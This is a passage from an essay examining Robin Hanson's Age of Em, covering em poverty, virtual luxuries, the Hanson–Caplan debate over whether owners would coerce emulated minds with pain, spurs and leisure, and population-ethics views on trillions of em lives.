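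Video games are a closer match to an em's virtual luxuries. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2017), Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils and colleagues studied American men aged 21 to 30, whose working hours had fallen more than those of older men. They estimated that improvements in gaming and other recreational computing since 2004 explained about half of the increase in these men's leisure. The young men's reported happiness rose over the same period, even though fewer of them had jobs. This is some evidence that people with low earnings can enjoy themselves in virtual surroundings. But many of these men lived with their parents, who paid for their housing and food. An em that cut its working hours to play games would need someone else to pay for its hardware.

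### Where an em differs from a poor person with a phone

A phone can't repair a damp flat, treat a bad tooth or make a violent street safe. Housing, food and health care make up about half of the average American household's spending, and a larger share of a poor household's. Cheap copying has done little to lower their prices. One reader of Caplan's first post said he would take a real sandwich over a virtual date with a film star, which is a sensible choice for a hungry person.

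An em's house, meals and healthy body are all parts of a simulation, so cheap copying covers things that today's poor have to buy at full price. The 6 percent figure therefore understates what virtual goods would be worth to an em, because it leaves out everything that people still need in physical form. A poor em would be more like someone who gets entertainment, housing, food and good health for free and pays only to stay alive.

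An em is worse off when it comes to that last payment. Every digital good needs hardware, and hardware can become more expensive, as phones and computers did when memory chips ran short in 2026. A person who can't afford a new phone keeps the old one or goes without, but an em can't run at all without hardware.

The em in the earlier example pays 100 a day for its brain and 0.1 for its surroundings, and has nothing left over. If hardware prices rise by 20 percent and its income stays the same, it can afford only 20 hours of existence a day instead of 24. In the simple wage model, pay would eventually rise to match the new cost, but only because there would be fewer ems. Until then, giving up its mansion would buy the em a little over one extra minute a day.

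## Whether virtual luxury would make em lives good

Hanson grants that most ems would be poor and would work most of the time, but he thinks they could still live well. In a passage of the book that Caplan quotes, Hanson says poor ems need not suffer hunger, pain, grime, exhaustion, hard labour or sudden unexpected death. Most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging. They would have excellent entertainment in their free time, and a comfortable retirement once they could no longer compete at work. He also thinks poverty brings less shame when almost everyone is poor.

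Cheap virtual scenery spares ems grime and keeps them entertained, but it can't make a job interesting or protect anyone's standing. In the chapter summaries on the book's website, Hanson describes retirees whom other ems see only on request and a class system in which faster ems rank higher. An em might therefore be quite ashamed of its speed even if it felt no shame about its income.

An em could retire cheaply, but its retirement might be very short. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, imagines an em with $10 in savings when a year at normal speed costs $100. At a thousandth of that speed, the em would need 10 cents a year, which a 1 percent return on its savings would cover indefinitely. But Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two of calendar time, and says little about what follows. If normal speed is human speed, the retired em would experience about 17 hours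 in two years.

### Whether owners would use pain

Whoever controls an em's hardware can spare it hunger, but can also make it hungry, in pain and miserable at almost no cost, because this takes only the right signals to its simulated nerves. Hanson warned in 1994 that torture would leave no physical evidence on an upload, and that pirates who stole one upload might torture millions of its copies into working as slaves.

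In his 2016 review, Caplan asked why ems' creators would not routinely threaten them with the miseries that Hanson says ems need not suffer, and carry out the threats to make them credible. Hanson's answer in the book is that employers almost never use pain in advanced industrial jobs today, which suggests that it doesn't motivate such workers well. Caplan replied that today's workers would quit. Where workers could not quit, as in the slave labour systems of Stalin and the Nazis, their masters used pain freely, and even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution.

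In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson said he had never claimed that ems would not be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. He pointed out that Soviet and Nazi slaves were not known for their productivity, and that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work. He thought the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody gets good work from those people by torturing them.

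Caplan answered at Econlib that the camps existed to crush enemies, not to maximise output, and that the research on motivation covers people who are free to leave. He argued that slave owners in the past often mixed rewards with punishments because they didn't know how much each slave could produce, so harsh quotas led to much useless punishment. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile would have to kill nine slaves in ten. Caplan (2016) suggests that an owner of ems could find out how much they can produce by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives, and holding all the other copies to whatever those few achieve.

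That would work for a million copies doing the same task. Peter McCluskey objected in the comments that it requires tasks to stay uniform for what ems would experience as a long time. A human owner who checked on typical ems once a day would see them once every three or four of their years, about as often as a shipowner once heard from sailors on the longest voyages. Em overseers could watch more closely, and AI systems could probably do it more cheaply, which helps Caplan's case. But close watching is not much use when nobody knows in advance what good work would look like.

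In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights. An owner who holds all three can use "full control", which suits work like rowing a galley or picking cotton. For complicated work, owners have often let slaves decide the details and keep some of what they earned, or just demanded payment on a debt. Hanson expects full control to be efficient for a few em jobs. For the rest, he thinks debt would give investors nearly everything slavery could, without hurting motivation. His history is less reliable than his economics. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economist Bradley Hansen (2016) called some of the review's statements simply wrong. For instance, Hanson had put slaves at about 10 percent of the American South's population, but they made up about a third of the population of the slave states in 1860.

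Hanson also argues that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. Suppose an em's hardware costs 100 a day and a free em earns 101. An owner who pays only for the hardware gains 1, and the cost of guarding the em could easily exceed that. This is a good argument that owners would gain little by underpaying ems, but it doesn't address using pain to make them work harder. If fear of pain raised output by 5 percent, the owner would gain about another 5 a day, and competitors would be under pressure to do the same.

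The dispute depends on whether pain makes skilled people more productive in the long run, and neither side has good evidence. Hanson's examples are mostly workers who could leave, and Caplan's best example is a single weapons programme. Caplan also weakens his own case in a later post, which argues that docile slaves are the most profitable kind because their owners need not spend anything on frightening them (Caplan 2016). If owners copy only docile people, they will seldom have a reason to hurt the copies.

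Caplan expects few humans to object to how ems are treated, since he thinks people would treat them much like characters in a video game. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so unless people are killed for their scans, the first people scanned will be volunteers who regard ems as human and expect decent treatment. That protects the first ems better than it protects their copies centuries of subjective time later.

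### How much leisure there would be

An em that is awake for 16 hours and works for 12 has 4 hours of leisure, or 25 percent of its waking life. Suppose that it also makes 24 one-hour spurs that day. Together, the em and its spurs are awake for 40 hours, and leisure is only 10 percent of that time. Hanson suggests the 12-hour day and the hour-long tasks, but the number of spurs is invented for illustration. He does expect spurs to do most em work. In this example, that would require more than 12 hours of spur work, so leisure would be less than 4 hours in 28, or about 14 percent.

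A spur might get no rest at all. Alexander quotes figures from the book that put the decline in mental performance at about 0.1 percent per minute of work and the recovery at 1 percent per minute of rest. An hour of work therefore requires six minutes of rest, but a spur that ends after an hour never has to take them. Alexander also imagines an em that spends every day on holiday, while a thousand copies made each morning work for 24 hours and are then deleted. Every worker would remember a life of constant holidays, but only about 0.1 percent of the total time experienced by the em and its copies would be holiday.

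Pleasant memories may put a spur in a good mood, but how good its life is depends mostly on its work. Suppose an hour in the mansion is worth +10 to an em, on a scale where 0 is neither good nor bad. Without spurs, the 4 hours of leisure outweigh the 12 hours of work as long as the work is no worse than −3.3 an hour. With 24 spurs, there are 36 hours of work, so the limit is −1.1 an hour. Luxury can therefore make up for a lot of mildly tedious work, but not for much misery. If the work is slightly enjoyable, at +1 an hour, those 36 hours add almost as much as the leisure does.

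Some people expect em work to be very enjoyable. A reader at Overcoming Bias argued that people are both happiest and most productive in a state of "flow", or complete absorption in a task, so an em world without leisure could be a utopia. Another reader thought that one kind of fulfilment forever would be a form of wireheading, or direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. Alexander worries that employers might literally wirehead ems, giving them the equivalent of powerful stimulants and controlling their reward centres until they could think of nothing but the task in front of them.

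Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this would make them worse workers. He says that breaks improve productivity however motivated a worker is, that wandering minds notice hidden problems and opportunities, and that love and friendship help people work together. This is a reasonable defence of leisure for an em with a long career, but a much weaker one for a spur, which has an hour to do one task and no future in which to benefit from a friendship.

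### Whether competition would favour happy ems

In the 1994 essay, the willing few whose copies displace everyone else are capable people who "value life even when life is hard". They need not be happy, since people can want to stay alive because they fear death, feel responsible for others or hope that things will improve.

Critics have imagined a world full of uploads that love life but are unhappy. Hanson responds that people who think so must also think that most humans and animals in history had lives not worth living. A critic can avoid that uncomfortable conclusion by saying that past lives were worth living but that better lives would be preferable to more lives like them. The comparison with past lives also leaves open how happy ems would be, since nothing in history selected people as quickly or precisely as copying would.

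One of Hanson's reasons for thinking ems would be happy is that productive people tend to be happier. How far this applies to ems depends on why they are. If happiness makes people work better, employers who copy the best workers will get happy ones without trying to. But productive people may be happier because their work brings them money and admiration. Ems would have little money, and they would find it hard to stand out among colleagues who are all, by Hanson's description, as elite as Olympic gold medallists.

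Nick Bostrom does not settle in *Superintelligence* whether em lives would be good. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, he thinks employers would probably select people who like working, and that ems would escape some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury. But happiness would last only if it helped ems compete. In the long run, the minds that earn most might have no valuable experiences, or no experiences at all.

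Asking ems whether their lives are good would not settle the question. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 would call their lives worth living under almost any conditions, and employers copy only those 10. All of a trillion ems might then say they were content, but their answers would be evidence of only ten people's attitudes. Their willingness to be copied is not much better as evidence, because people often choose things that they don't expect to make them happy. Hanson himself stresses, in a passage quoted in Bet On It's *The Opposite of What Robin Says*, that people pick money over sleep, leisure and friends even when they expect to be less happy as a result.

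Selection would also change how ems feel about ending. Hanson expected it to favour uploads for whom the end of a short-lived copy, or spur, is like forgetting a party they were too drunk to remember. If spurs do feel that way, they will not spend their hour in dread, but they may still lose something when they end.

### What luxury adds to a life

If well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, virtual surroundings matter only for how they make an em feel. Freedom from toothache and illness would probably improve an em's well-being more than marble floors, which people get used to. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* suspected that luxury can give only so much pleasure, and Hanson's argument about virtual growth also implies a ceiling on enjoyment. Changing the em's mood might cost less than a mansion and work better. On this view, even an em whose boss controls its reward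 centre is doing very well, as long as the boss keeps the centre switched on.

Another theory holds that a life goes well when people get what they want. Luxury then benefits only those who want it, so a clan of workaholics who never look out of the window gains nothing from the view. Their lives could still go very well by this standard, because they want to work and exist, and they do both. Many people will find the standard too easy to meet. Alexander objects that the citizens of *Brave New World* also have plenty of food, little crime and full employment, and that people value much more than material security.

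A third approach lists things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as freedom, friendship, knowledge and achievement. Beautiful rooms do not make an em freer if it cannot afford an idle afternoon. Ems would do better on achievement, since their work is difficult and other people depend on it. Hanson told Alexander it was odd for one of the most productive people he knew, who had a demanding job and also wrote many long essays, to find value only in leisure. At Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked whether the lives of the workaholics around us are worth within a factor of ten of typical lives. Most people would surely say yes, but those workaholics can take a holiday or change jobs. A reader there also distinguished people who love their work from people who use it to cope.

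Someone might accept all this and still feel the mansion is worthless because it is fake. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this worry in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life because, besides having experiences, we want to do things and be a certain kind of person.

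An em's life differs from life in Nozick's machine because its friends are other ems with minds of their own, and the contracts it drafts bind actual clients. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real things made of computation, and that people in virtual worlds can make real choices and form real relationships, whereas Nozick's machine follows a script. If he is right, an em that knows its mansion is virtual is not deceived about it.

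Elsewhere in the book, Hanson describes something closer to Nozick's machine. He expects ems to agree to be placed occasionally in simulations that they cannot tell from reality at the time, and he thinks suspecting that they might be in one would keep them loyal. An em that talked a colleague out of a crime might later learn that the colleague was not real. Chalmers's defence of virtual worlds is less reassuring here, because the em was deceived about whom it had helped.

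### Trillions of lives

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked whether an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He called the claim that it could the "Repugnant Conclusion", and later pictured a life barely worth living as one of Muzak and potatoes. Trillions of ems on subsistence wages would not necessarily have lives like that. A life is barely worth living when the good in it only just outweighs the bad, and pay alone doesn't determine that balance. A poor em with absorbing work and good friends can have a life far above that level.

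A subsistence wage could coincide with a life barely worth living if copying stopped at the lowest income that uploads like the 1994 essay's contract lawyer would accept for a copy. The last copies would then have lives barely worth living in their makers' opinion. If that income left an em 2 a day to spend beyond its hardware cost of 100, wages would settle at 102. But if other uploads would be content with only hardware and cheap scenery, wages would fall to about 100, the least an em can run on, and those ems might think their lives very good.

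Even so, the moral verdict depends heavily on how one adds lives together. For example, 10 billion humans with a well-being of 50 each might be joined by a trillion ems at 5 each.

| | Total well-being | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 500 billion | 50 |
| With a trillion ems at +5 | 5.5 trillion | about 5.4 |
| With a trillion ems at −1 | −500 billion | about −0.5 |

On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, the ems at +5 make the world eleven times better. On the average view, they make it about nine times worse, although no human has lost anything and every em is glad to be alive. Ems at −1 make the world worse on both views. If decent surroundings raised each em from −1 to +1, providing them would add 2 trillion to the total for about a thousandth of the hardware bill.

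The average view also depends on what counts as one life. If each spur is a separate person, most people in the em world live for an hour, and average lifetime well-being falls sharply even if every hour is delightful. Making more spurs has no such effect if each is part of a longer life. The total view avoids this problem because an hour of enjoyment adds the same amount whoever has it. But on that view, enough mildly pleasant hours can outweigh any number of splendid lives, a conclusion Parfit found repugnant.

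Hanson is much closer to the total view. He judges the em world partly by how many creatures find their lives worth living, and he would welcome trillions of them in addition to the humans who would exist anyway. When Caplan (2016) asked him to rate possible futures from 0 to 10, he gave 2 to one in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out, and 5 to one that reaches the em stage, partly because civilisation would then have a decent chance of continuing. If biological humans died out a year later, he would still give it 4.9. Caplan was appalled that human extinction could lower his rating so little. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is an enormous harm when the future is worth so much.

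Caplan's reaction makes more sense given that he doubts ems would be conscious. In a short assessment of the book, he expects their lives to be hard, "if not hellish", if they are conscious. Otherwise, they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, and humans would get rich without harming anyone. One of his readers asked which part of the brain the engineers would have to leave out to make an em that isn't conscious. An em would behave as though it had feelings because it behaves like the original brain, but that alone doesn't prove that it has any.

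Uncertainty about whether ems are conscious reduces the expected value of good em lives and the expected harm of bad ones by the same proportion. If ems have a 50 percent chance of being conscious, the trillion ems at +5 count for 2.5 trillion instead of 5 trillion, and a trillion miserable ems count for half as much misery. That is still far too much misery for an owner to ignore, given how little it takes to leave the pain out.
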